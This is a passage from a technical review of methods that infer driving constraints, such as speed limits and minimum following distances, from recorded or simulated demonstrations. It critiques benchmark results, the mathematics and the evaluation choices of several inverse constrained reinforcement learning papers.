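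The policy observes 76 numbers, including its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. In one version of the task the true limit is a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h), and in another it is a minimum distance of 20 metres to other vehicles. A method has to work out which of the numbers matter and where the threshold lies. Gaurav and colleagues made this easier in their experiment with human trajectories by giving the constraint network only speed and distance.

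Once we know which quantity is limited, finding the threshold is simple. Every demonstration obeys the 40 m/s speed limit, so the highest demonstrated speed can't exceed it, and will be close to it if the expert ever drives near the limit. That maximum would be a useful baseline for judging the neural networks. With human recordings, it would only give the speed of the fastest driver.

### Why the limits are so loose

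At 30 m/s, roughly the average speed in highD, a 20-metre distance is a time gap of 0.67 seconds, which is below the German threshold for fines. A car could therefore satisfy the benchmark's distance limit and still break the law. In slow traffic, at 8 m/s (29 km/h), the same limit gives a generous gap of 2.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues themselves warn in their survey that a fixed minimum distance can be too cautious in some conditions and dangerously lax in others.

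Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial and error. They needed thresholds that an ordinary PPO policy often breaks to earn more reward, but that a policy trained with the true constraint can mostly respect. They first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s (108 and 126 km/h), which are closer to the limits in most countries. Many recorded cars were already driving faster than that at the start of the scenario, so the policy had broken the limit before it could act. Removing those scenarios would have allowed a more realistic limit.

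They also say that highD comes from German highways without a speed limit. The location alone doesn't establish that, because some German highways have limits, including three of the seven sites in exiD. The problem with the starting speeds remains either way, since a car that starts at 130 km/h breaks the simulator's 126 km/h limit regardless of the limit on the real road.

For distance, Liu and colleagues started from the recommended two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s, and also tried 40 metres. Policies trained with these limits often left the road to keep their distance. Their drives were therefore unsuitable as demonstrations, so the benchmark doesn't test any method on a following distance that a driving instructor would recommend.

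### Learning the limit with a classifier or a distribution

The benchmark compares four inference methods. Two of them, the adversarial method (GACL) and the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, appeared in earlier sections. The other two are a binary classifier and a variational method that Liu and colleagues developed.

The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's drives from the policy's, and its output is the feasibility score. PPO with a multiplier then trains the policy on the new scores, and the two steps alternate. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, an ideal classifier scores each action as the expert's rate of choosing it divided by the sum of the expert's and the policy's rates. In the four-gap example, where the unconstrained policy picks 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres on 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of trips, the scores would be 0, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.

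The 40-metre gap gets the same score as the 10-metre gap, although the absence of a 40-metre gap from ten drives is weak evidence of a limit. The maximum-entropy update lowers the score for 10 metres about 20 times as strongly as the score for 40 metres. The classifier's scores also change as the policy improves. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the classifier could not distinguish them and would give every action they take a score of 0.5.

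The variational method keeps the maximum-entropy model of the driver but replaces each single feasibility score with a probability distribution over possible scores:

$$\zeta(s,a)\sim \mathrm{Beta}(u,v),\qquad (u,v)=\log\!\big(1+e^{f(s,a)}\big)$$

Here $f$ is a neural network with two outputs, and the logarithm makes both $u$ and $v$ positive. The Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, has mean $u/(u+v)$, and narrows as $u$ and $v$ grow. For example, Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04. The network can therefore represent both a score and its uncertainty.

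Training maximises the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\zeta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\zeta\mid\mathcal{D})\;\|\;p(\zeta)\,\big]$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ when the scores come from the learned distribution $q$. The second is the KL divergence between $q$ and a prior $p(\zeta)$, which engineers choose before seeing any data. This term discourages the network from moving away from the prior without evidence. It replaces the penalty that Anwar and colleagues use to keep the constraint small and, unlike that penalty, also controls the spread of the scores.

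During policy training, the cost of an action is 1 minus a score drawn at random from its distribution. Liu and colleagues say this makes the policy cautious because it has to satisfy all the sampled constraints. However, the sampled costs average out to 1 minus the mean score. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) therefore give the same expected cost of 0.2, so greater uncertainty alone wouldn't make a policy more cautious if it only has to keep its average total cost within a budget.

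### The scores

The table shows the average and standard deviation of each method's violation rate and reward on the two highway tasks. The violation rate is the share of test drives that break the true limit, and the reward counts only drives that don't.

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (GACL) | 14% ± 9 | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19% ± 11 | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
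| Binary classifier | 33% ± 15 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33% ± 15 | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 31% ± 15 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41% ± 17 | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| Variational | 24% ± 12 | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31% ± 15 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

Apart from GACL, whose car often left the road, the variational method broke the limits least often. It still broke them on a quarter to a third of drives, even though the demonstrations it learned from never do.

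Its lead is small compared with the uncertainty. Excluding GACL, the methods' average rewards on each task differ by less than 3 points, while the standard deviations are about 11. Liu and colleagues trained each method with only three random seeds on the highway. They report 100 test runs in one place and 50 in another. Even with 100 runs, chance alone would shift a 30% violation rate by about 5 percentage points either way.

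In Liu and colleagues' significance tests, the variational method does significantly better than maximum entropy on both limits, and better than the classifier on speed. On distance, its 31% is not significantly different from the classifier's 33%. Each test compares drives by policies from one training run, and they then average the results over the seeds. This accounts for random variation between test drives but not between training runs, which is probably the larger problem with three seeds.

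Baert and colleagues, who later used the same task, point out that some cars start in a state that already breaks the limit, so even the expert can't avoid every violation. The 24% and 31% therefore include some drives in which no policy could have avoided a violation. Liu and colleagues compare the methods with the expert, whose performance the benchmark plots, and conclude that the methods have plenty of room to improve.

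Collisions also remained, especially with the distance limit, and Liu and colleagues call them a main limitation of all the methods. Log replay may cause some of them, because the recorded cars behind don't brake when the policy slows down to open a gap in front.

When the expert had to respect both the speed and distance limits, the policies learned from its drives had about the same violation rates as with a single limit but earned much less reward. On five simulated robots, where the limits were on position, the variational method's violation rate ranged from 0% to 59%, and no method was consistently best.

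### Whether the policy obeys and whether the limit is right

All these scores measure how the trained policy drives, so they are only indirect evidence of the limit the method inferred. Suppose the true speed limit is 40 m/s but a method infers 30 m/s. A policy that respects the inferred limit never exceeds 40 m/s, so its violation rate is zero. The only sign of the error would be a lower reward, because the policy drives more slowly than it needs to.

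Liu and colleagues compared the learned constraint with the true one cell by cell in a small grid. Most methods produced policies that matched the expert's well, but their constraints differed significantly from the true one and usually forbade too much. The terms meant to keep the constraint small had little effect. The paper doesn't plot the learned limits for the highway, so it doesn't show whether any method placed the speed limit near 40 m/s or the distance limit near 20 metres.

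Conversely, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can fail to match the expert even when the learned constraint is exactly right, and that training with a multiplier is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Some of the violations in the table may therefore come from the policy training rather than the inference. More reliable algorithms exist, but they might take too long to run in every round of the inference loop.

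### Causal entropy and readable rules

Baert and colleagues ran their causal-entropy method on both highway limits in 2023, again with demonstrations from a simulated expert. They used 50 demonstrations for the speed limit and 20 for the distance limit, and averaged over ten seeds instead of three. Their method beat the adversarial, maximum-entropy and variational methods by a large margin in both reward and violations. They attribute this advantage to the unpredictability of traffic, which the older driver models treat as partly under the driver's control. The explanation is plausible, but their method also uses a different cost network and trains it differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of causal entropy.

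Baert and colleagues measure violations differently from the original benchmark, so the rates aren't comparable. They count the share of time steps that break the limit, and end each test drive at the first violation. A drive that breaks the limit at its 200th step therefore counts as 0.5%, but as a full violation in the original benchmark. They present the highway scores only as charts.

Later that year, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, described a method that produces constraints an engineer can read. It divides the demonstrations into boxes, each defined by a minimum and a maximum for some of the features, and forbids everything outside them. A speed limit would appear as a numerical rule, such as "speed above 39.8 m/s". The method initially produces far too many rules, so the researchers train a policy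 under all of them and count how often it breaks each one. They delete the rules that this reward-seeking policy hardly ever breaks, because those probably don't correspond to real constraints.

The researchers applied the method to simulated robots and to a highway environment built from highD. On the robots, which also learned from a simulated expert, the method came close to the expert's reward and cost. The causal-entropy method failed to find a satisfactory policy on the robot tasks, which the researchers attribute to the greater complexity of these tasks. The causal-entropy method's lead on the highway therefore does not show that it works better in general.

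### Choosing a confidence level

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that, unlike these, lets an engineer set a confidence level as well as supply demonstrations. The method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

Like the variational method, it represents feasibility with a Beta distribution, this time over the score $\zeta(\tau)$ of a whole trajectory. The researchers suggest thinking of this score as the share of people who would judge the drive safe. Instead of a random draw or the mean, the method uses a low quantile $\zeta^*(\tau)$, chosen so that

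$$P\big(\zeta(\tau)\ge\zeta^*(\tau)\big)\ge\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the confidence level. At 70% confidence, $\zeta^*$ is the value that the true score exceeds with a probability of 70%. The table shows the result for the two distributions from before.

| Distribution | Mean | Score at 70% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

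A higher confidence level lowers the score, which makes the constraint stricter. More evidence brings the score back towards the mean. Averaging over random draws doesn't provide this caution under uncertainty.

A neural network estimates the two parameters by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a vote for "feasible" and a fraction for "infeasible", so the distribution can narrow as the number of demonstrations grows. The rest of the loop follows Anwar and colleagues, with $\zeta^*$ in place of their feasibility score.

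The method also helps engineers decide whether they have enough data. With few demonstrations, a constraint must be strict to meet the confidence level, so the policy earns little reward. If the reward is too low, the engineer can collect more demonstrations and repeat the inference. In a test on a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, the reward rose as demonstrations increased from 100 to 300, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20% in each case. Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

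Subramanian and colleagues tested their method on both highway limits at 70% confidence. They describe the demonstrations as human trajectories from highD, but they prepared the data as the original benchmark did, and its demonstrations come from the simulated expert. Their method broke the limits less often than all four benchmark methods and earned more reward. They repeated the training 50 times, and all the differences in the final tests were statistically significant. This is much stronger evidence than three seeds can provide. But they, too, give the scores only as charts, and they did not test the causal-entropy method, so it is unclear which of the two methods is better on this task.

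The improvement takes a lot of computation, mainly because the method compares every trajectory with every demonstration. The highway experiments took 95 hours on average on a machine with two A100 graphics processors, compared with 10 to 12 hours per seed for the original benchmark on older hardware. The researchers warn that the method doesn't scale well to very large sets of demonstrations.

Subramanian and colleagues treat violation rates below 30% on the robots as agreeing with a confidence level of 70%, but that level is not the share of drives on which the car obeys the limit. Suppose the true minimum distance is 20 metres and the method infers 19. The inferred limit is too loose by only a metre, yet a policy that always follows at exactly 19 metres breaks the true limit on every drive. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the policy will respect the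 true constraint.

They also reverse the inequality in their driving example. They describe a 90% confidence level as giving a gap that is no longer than the true safe minimum 90% of the time, which would usually be too short. For the learned constraint to be at least as strict as the true one, the learned gap has to be at least as long as the true safe minimum.

### Human demonstrations with a known limit

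More recent driving studies use other tasks, so their scores can't be added to the benchmark's series. *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories* (Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues, 2024) uses human demonstrations from inD's intersections and from TrafficJams, a set of congested highway recordings. Its planner proposes several trajectories and weights each one by a learned feasibility score. To train the score, a program assigns 0 to any proposal that leads to a collision, leaves the map or leaves the car stuck for no reason, and 1 to the proposal closest to the human's trajectory.

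Adding the collision constraint to pure imitation reduced the collision rate from 29.6% to 22.9% on inD and from 36.9% to 30.5% in the traffic jams, averaged over five seeds. With all three constraints, the rate in the jams fell to 27.1%. However, the network learns to predict violations of rules that the researchers wrote down, so these results provide little evidence about whether it can recover an unstated speed or distance limit.

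*DRIVE* (2025) also uses inD and directly compares its learned constraints with the true obstacles. Its forbidden areas were scattered at random before training and closely matched the obstacles after 24 passes through the data. The highway benchmark would be more informative with a similar comparison for its speed and distance limits.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines human demonstrations with a known limit. People steered simulated robots by keyboard through tasks whose hazards were fixed in advance, and completed them without touching a hazard or crossing a boundary. The researchers recorded 40 of these demonstrations per task and used them to train several methods, including the variational one, with three seeds each. The table compares the variational method with the human demonstrators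 and with PPO trained without a constraint. The cost measures how much a robot violated the true limits.

| Task | Human: reward / cost | No constraint: reward / cost | Variational: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 26.7 / 57 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 32.6 / 409 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 11.7 / 432 | −14.1 / 35 |
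| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 0.7 / 239 | −9.1 / 56 |

The variational method learned the boundary well and lost little reward. In the first task, it did no better than an unconstrained policy. In the last two, it reduced the cost considerably, but the robot no longer accomplished the task. The method seems to be best at recovering simple position thresholds, which resemble speed limits.

None of these tasks involves traffic, but the same design would work for driving. Researchers could ask people to keep a given minimum distance while driving in a simulator, record them, and measure how close the inferred distance comes to it. The demonstrations would include human habits and mistakes, but the correct distance would still be known.

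## Can constraints be learned from what human drivers never do?

Most of the methods so far compare human demonstrations with the driving of a reward-maximizing policy. Another approach uses only the demonstrations. It models which combinations of speed, distance and position are common in human driving, and treats all other combinations as suspect.

A density estimate models how common each behaviour is. In the four-gap example, seven of the ten drivers kept 20 metres and three kept 30, so the estimated density is zero at both 10 and 40 metres. A rule that forbids everything below some density would forbid both gaps, even though the absence of the 40-metre gap is weak evidence of a constraint, because that gap earns so little reward. Some density-based methods therefore add a step to separate what drivers avoided from what they had no reason to do.

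### Rejecting plans that look unlike human driving

Rezaee and Yadmellat learned constraints from human drivers on the Hollywood Freeway. They represented each moment as a small overhead image of the road, centred on the ego vehicle. The image's layers show the positions of other vehicles, their speeds along and across the road, and the lane markings. More layers in the same format show the ego vehicle's own position and speed, which represent its action.

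A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses these images into a short list of numbers and rebuilds them from that list. It trains only on human driving, so it rebuilds familiar situations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the error indicates how unusual a manoeuvre is. When Rezaee and Yadmellat gave it an artificial scene with another car much too close to the ego vehicle, that car was missing from the rebuilt image.

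A second network, a classifier, becomes the constraint. It starts from the autoencoder's weights and trains in a loop:

1. For each human drive, the planner finds the plan with the highest reward among those the classifier permits.
2. The algorithm labels every step of the human drive as permitted.
3. It labels a step of the planner's plan as forbidden only if the autoencoder rates that step as sufficiently unlike human driving.
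4. The classifier trains on these labels, and the loop repeats.

In the four-gap example, the planner first picks 10 metres, which no human did, so the algorithm forbids it. The planner then picks 20 metres, which resembles human driving and gets no "forbidden" label. It never picks 40 metres, so that gap doesn't get a "forbidden" label either. The third step also prevents the contradictory labels that an ordinary classifier receives once the planner drives like the humans.

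In the test, the planner chose among 91 candidates, each combining one of seven positions across the road with one of 13 speeds between 0 and 24 m/s. Its plans led to a collision in 0.5% of cases and left the road in 0.3%. In 1.6% of cases, the classifier rejected all 91 candidates. Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute this to rather aggressive constraints, which also kept the collision rate low.

These rates are for single plans of a few seconds, with the surrounding cars replayed from logs. If each plan lasted five seconds and the car completed every one, a 0.5% collision rate would mean a crash about every 17 minutes. A real planner would revise its plan long before the end, which could prevent many of these crashes, but small errors could also build up from one plan to the next. Rezaee and Yadmellat avoided a longer test because the replayed cars can't react. They also give no results for the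 same planner without the learned constraint, so it is unclear how many collisions the constraint prevented.

The image covers 64 metres of road, 32 of them ahead of the ego vehicle. At the average NGSIM speed of 29 km/h, the vehicle takes about four seconds to drive those 32 metres, but at 100 km/h it takes little more than one. The same network couldn't learn a two-second gap on a free-flowing motorway, because the car ahead would be outside the image.

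### Rules that an engineer can read

The decision trees of Baert and colleagues also model where the demonstrations lie, but describe the region with numerical limits. The algorithm starts with one box around all the data. For each feature, such as speed, it estimates the density of the recorded values and divides their range into intervals around the peaks. It keeps the cut that separates the data most cleanly, then repeats the process inside each interval. This step doesn't require a simulator or a guess about the driver's goal.

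In an example from Baert and colleagues, an agent has to cross a square from the lower left to the upper right. The experts go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side. Two boxes cover their paths, one with $x$ from 0.1 to 0.7 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other with $x$ from 0.7 to 0.9 and $y$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Baert and colleagues then prune the rules that a reward-seeking policy rarely breaks, which leaves only one. It forbids $y$ above 0.3 while $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.7, which is where the shortcut runs.

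The highway demonstrations came from human drivers in the highD dataset. The main limits that remained after pruning are below, with the paper's numbers taken to be in metres and metres per second.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Speed along the road | 20.7 to 47.5 m/s (74 to 171 km/h) |
| Speed across the road | up to about 0.95 m/s either way |
| Distance to the cars ahead and behind in the same lane | at least 18.8 m |
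| Distance to the left road edge | at least 4.4 m |
| Distance to the right road edge | at least 2.0 m |

An engineer can easily see what is wrong with these rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. The minimum distance doesn't grow with speed, so it amounts to a gap of 0.9 seconds at the lowest permitted speed and 0.4 seconds at the highest. The ego vehicle also breaks a rule whenever another driver tailgates it. And a car that comes up behind a queue has to break either the minimum speed or the minimum distance. The algorithm learned to prohibit slow driving because it is rare in highD, where traffic was mostly flowing.

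Another learned rule applies to a car in the right-hand lane. If the nearest car behind in the next lane to the left is more than about 326 metres away, the nearest car ahead in that lane must be within 345 metres. A car with an almost empty lane beside it therefore breaks the rule by staying in the right-hand lane. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable because it makes the policy prefer the left or middle lane.

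Pruning should have removed rules like these, because a policy rewarded for arriving early gains nothing by driving slowly. But the published set includes every rule that the policy broke in at least 0.1% of checks over the whole of training. Early in training, a policy breaks many rules by accident, and those violations could easily keep a false rule in the set.

Baert and colleagues trained policies on 52 highD scenarios and on all 3,000, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. With the learned rules, the car left the road less often, collided less and earned more reward than with no constraint or with hand-written penalties for crashing and leaving the road. They report the results only as charts. It is unsurprising that the car stayed on the road more, since two of the rules keep it away from the edges, and an engineer could have written both without any data. A comparison with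 a few such hand-written limits would show how much the recordings contributed.

The tests of whether rules transfer between tasks used only simulated robots and demonstrations from simulated experts. The table shows how a simple point robot performed with different sets of rules. The cost measures how much the robot broke the true constraint.

| Task | Source of the rules | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
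| Reach a goal | Same robot, same task | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Reach a goal | Car-like robot, same task | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Reach a goal | Same robot, pushing a box | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push a box | Same robot, same task | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Push a box | Car-like robot, same task | 0.5 | 25.7 |
| Push a box | Same robot, reaching a goal | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Rules learned from a different robot worked fairly well, but rules learned from a different task did not. Both tasks had the same kind of hazards, so rules that captured the true constraint should have transferred. Experts pushing a box visit fewer kinds of state than experts heading for a goal, and the learned rules reflect this narrower range as well as the hazards. Rules learned from cars that stay in lane could similarly forbid much of what a merging car has to do.

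### A safety argument that needs convexity

Baert and colleagues justify their method with a result from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The result assumes that a policy's cost is a weighted sum of its average features, such as its average speed. If two policies stay within the budget, any mixture of them does too, because its cost is a weighted average of theirs. The feature averages of safe policies therefore form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

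Baert and colleagues reason that their boxes are convex and that a union of convex sets is convex. The second claim is false in general, and their own illustration is a counterexample. The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie in the permitted boxes, but the learned rule forbids their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over. A policy could spend half its time at each of those permitted points and have an average outside the boxes. Conversely, a car that alternates between gaps of 5 and 55 metres has an average gap of 30 metres, despite the time it spends too close. A weighted sum of averages can't express a minimum distance, because that limit applies at each moment.

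Making the region convex would do more harm than good, because the smallest convex region containing both boxes also contains most of the shortcut the experts avoided. The method works on the illustration because the region isn't convex. Its safety then depends on the simpler assumption that every point inside a box is permitted, including points no demonstration reached. This may be reasonable for small boxes full of data, but smaller boxes require a deeper tree, and Baert and colleagues warn that a deeper tree may forbid states that are merely absent from the demonstrations.

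### A likelihood with a trivial solution

*DRIVE* gives each change of state a score and builds that score into a planner. The score comes from human trajectories at one of the inD intersections. It uses an exponential form like that of the maximum-entropy models:

$$p_\theta(s'\mid s)=\frac{e^{-\phi_\theta(s,s')}}{Z_\theta(s)},\qquad Z_\theta(s)=\int e^{-\phi_\theta(s,s'')}\,ds''$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ is the learned, nonnegative cost of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The planner permits a move if its cost is at most 0.05.

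The paper gives the log-likelihood as a constant minus the sum of the costs of the recorded moves. This formula treats $Z$ as fixed, but $Z$ depends on the costs. If $Z$ were constant, a cost function that is zero everywhere would maximize the likelihood, because costs can't be negative, and the planner would then permit every move.

The effect of $Z$ is visible in a state with two possible moves, holding the distance or closing in. Suppose the recorded drivers always hold. If both moves cost 0, the model gives holding a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −0.69. Raising the cost of closing in to 3 increases that probability to 95% and its logarithm to −0.05. The full likelihood is therefore higher under the second cost function, whereas the printed formula gives both cost functions the same value.

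The settings in the paper's appendix suggest that the program departs from the formula. The network has a single output, a predicted likelihood, and the reward for policy training adds 10 points when that likelihood is at least 0.5 and subtracts 50 when it is below 0.3. Such a network avoids the trivial solution only if its training includes moves that should score low, such as random or colliding ones, or accounts for $Z$ in some other way. The forbidden areas on the paper's maps gradually came to match the true obstacles, which is evidence that training did more than maximise the printed formula. The paper's signs are also inconsistent elsewhere. One of the planner's listed objectives is to maximise the sum of $\phi$, which would favour the least human-like of the permitted moves.

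### What the planner enforces

The method learns only the limit on $\phi$ from the recordings. The researchers themselves set the top speed at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the maximum acceleration at 5 m/s² and the minimum distance to the car ahead at 10 metres. Most cars in highD would start above a 50 km/h cap, so the highway tests presumably used a higher one.

*DRIVE* reports that its plans never violate the learned constraint. The planner discards plans with a cost above 0.05, and the evaluation counts moves above the same threshold as violations, so a violation rate near zero mainly shows that the planner works. The result would be the same if the learned cost were wrong or zero everywhere. The other methods also scored close to zero, as the results on an unseen inD recording show. The first column, labeled "Convex" in the paper, appears to be its own method.

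| Limit broken | *DRIVE* | Maximum-entropy learning | Constrained policy optimisation | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Speed limit | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 32.2% |
| Collision or minimum distance | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The last row is labelled "collision" but corresponds to the 10-metre limit, so it may include close approaches. The methods have nearly the same results, except for beam search, which often broke the speed limit. On highD, the planner broke the learned constraint in 0.00% of cases and the collision or distance limit in 4.6%. A constraint learned from people who avoided collisions should have excluded some of the plans that broke that limit.

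The planner solves a convex optimisation problem, in which any plan that can't be improved by a small change is the best plan overall. Keeping 10 metres away from another car isn't a convex requirement, because the permitted positions surround a forbidden circle. For highD the researchers replace it with a limit along the road, so the ego vehicle has to stay either at least 10 metres behind the lead car or at least 10 metres ahead of it for the whole plan. This hand-set rule, not the learned score, rules out overtaking. When the aim was to minimise travel time, the solver found no plan for 161 of 1,018 pairs of cars, and an initial check flagged 42 pairs that were too close at the start or end. Human drivers had completed all of these drives.

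### When rare looks forbidden

A manoeuvre may be missing from a recording because drivers must not do it or because they seldom need to, and a density model can't distinguish the two cases. Drivers are allowed to swerve around a ladder lying in the road or pull onto the hard shoulder with a burst tyre. If such an event happened once in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be a 64% chance of finding none in the 447 hours of highD. An automated car that had learned to reject everything unfamiliar would then be least able to act in an emergency, when it is more likely to need an unusual manoeuvre.

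More data would help with common manoeuvres but wouldn't settle where the cut-off belongs. Density also depends on how researchers measure a quantity. If drivers chose gaps evenly between 10 and 100 metres, every gap in that range would have the same density when measured in metres, and no cut-off would single out the short ones. If a researcher instead measured closeness as 1 divided by the gap, the density at 100 metres would be 100 times that at 10 metres. A cut-off could then forbid the short gaps, although the drivers' choices are the same.

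Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues give each plan two scores, one for how closely it resembles the human driver's and one for how safe it is, so a plan can be unusual without being forbidden. But they train the safety score with a measure of how similar two trajectories are, so resemblance to the human driver still influences which plans are permitted.

### Alternatives that would have paid better

Another way to find forbidden behaviour is to construct drives that the expert could have made, and treat as forbidden those that would have earned more reward than the expert's own. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this idea in a small example with four demonstrations, which alone left 256 possible constraints. Adding unsafe trajectories generated by the method reduced these to three.

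Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend it to systems whose dynamics nobody has written down. They first train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, 24 steps long, add random changes to the expert's actions and use the network to predict the outcome. Each alternative gets the value

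$$J=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{23} r_{23}+\gamma^{24}\,V$$

where $r_0$ to $r_{23}$ are the rewards at the 24 steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ estimates the reward still to come from the final state. Without that last term, a car could look better off for accelerating towards a stationary queue. If an alternative is worth more than the expert's own actions, the method treats it as forbidden.

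The justification is a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the expert's drive is the best one permitted and that the predictions and $V$ are exact. If an alternative broke no limit, the expert could have followed it for all 24 steps and then continued in the best permitted way. That would have earned more than the best permitted drive, which is impossible, so the alternative must break a limit somewhere.

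In five tasks with simulated robots and simulated experts, 92% to 100% of the alternatives that the method selected contained a violation, even though the predictions were approximate. The method would rarely select the 40-metre gap in the running example, because that gap earns less reward than the gaps people chose. Unlike a density model, the method requires evidence beyond an action's rarity in the human data to classify it as forbidden.

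A network that learned only from such alternatives rejected every state in the test data, so Zhang and colleagues add a second signal from the demonstrations, based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimal choice under constraints. If the expert could have earned more reward with a slightly different action, a constraint must have ruled that action out, so the expert was probably right at the constraint's boundary. This helps the network locate that boundary. The table gives averages over the five robot tasks.

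| Training signal | Ranking of states | Error in share permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paying alternatives only | 0.78 | 53 points |
| KKT conditions only | 0.56 | 23 points |
| Both | 0.75 | 12 points |

The ranking score is the probability that the network rates a random forbidden state as worse than a random permitted one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The error is the percentage-point difference between the share of test data the network permits and the share the true constraint permits.

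Another version of the experiment is directly relevant to the confusion between rare and forbidden behavior. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with the demonstrations as permitted examples and higher-reward alternatives as forbidden ones, but without the full optimality conditions. It permitted only 1% to 15% of the test data, whereas the true constraints permitted 26% to 77%. Rezaee and Yadmellat's classifier learns from similar labels, which may partly explain why it sometimes rejected every plan. Zhang and colleagues' complete method also permitted less than the true constraint on all five tasks, but by a much smaller margin.

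The complete method also broke the true limits 35% to 97% less often than ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from a fixed dataset and needs some drives that may be unsafe. On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true obstacles averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Road recordings contain few crashes, so a method that needs only safe drives would suit them well.

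Nobody in that study drove a car, however, and the proof requires an expert who earns the highest permitted reward, which human drivers don't. In the four-gap example, three drivers kept 30 metres. A 20-metre gap would have earned each of them more reward, so the method would treat it as forbidden, although the other seven drivers chose it. Those seven drives would train the network to allow it, and the result would depend on how heavily the engineer weights each signal. Zhang and colleagues list the need to set these weights for each task as a limitation. They also note that the alternatives are only as good as the predictions away from the demonstrations. In traffic, those predictions would have to include how other drivers respond to a car that cuts in closer than anyone in the recording did.

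## What if the recorded drivers speed, tailgate or differ from one another?

Speeding is so common that any large traffic recording will contain many instances of it. In the UK Department for Transport's speed compliance statistics for 2023, 45% of cars exceeded the limit on free-flowing motorways, and 44% did so on roads with a 30 mph limit. Close following is about as common. On three-lane German motorways, UDV found that more than a third of gaps between vehicles were under two seconds at normal speeds. A method that treats these drivers as experts can learn their violations as well as the limits they respect.

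### What a few tailgaters do to a learned limit

In the four-gap example, no recorded driver kept the 10-metre gap, although it earned the most reward. The table shows how often a reward-maximising policy tailgates under a learned hard constraint and under a learned soft one if some recorded drivers do keep that gap.

| Recorded drivers at 10 m | Hard: policy at 10 m | Soft: cost of 10 m | Soft: policy at 10 m |
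|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.2 | 50% |

Because Scobee and Sastry's hard constraint can't forbid anything in the demonstrations, a single tailgater is enough to make the policy tailgate on every trip, even if 95% of the drivers never did.

More data makes this problem worse because the limit can only loosen as the recording grows. If one driver in 1,000 follows at five metres, a recording of 100 drivers has about a 10% chance of including such a driver, while a recording of 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. Engineers could discard the most extreme drivers first, but their choice of how many to discard would largely set the limit.

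The soft constraint has a budget of 0.1, no cost can exceed 1, and the method assigns a cost only to the 10-metre gap. When 5% of drivers tailgate, their average cost is 0.05, which is within the budget, so the gap keeps its full cost of 1. When 20% tailgate, the cost has to fall to 0.5 to bring the human average down to 0.1. The policy can then tailgate on 20% of trips within the same budget. It ends up tailgating as often as the drivers did or on 10% of trips, which is the most the budget allows at full cost, whichever is more.

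An engineer can improve on this by training the final policy with a smaller budget than the one used for inference. With a budget of 0.01, the policy tailgates on 1% of trips if 5% of the recorded drivers tailgated, and on 5% of trips if half of them did. The engineer can't tell from the recording whether 1% is the right figure.

A maximum-entropy feasibility function also reproduces the recorded rate of tailgating. If the other gaps keep a score of 1, a 10-metre gap scores about 0.03 when 5% of drivers tailgate, 0.14 when 20% do and 0.55 when 50% do. A planner that discards every plan scoring below 0.5 would rule out tailgating in the first two cases and permit it in the last, so a gradual rise in tailgating among the recorded drivers can change the car's behaviour abruptly.

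### Demonstrations that break a known rule

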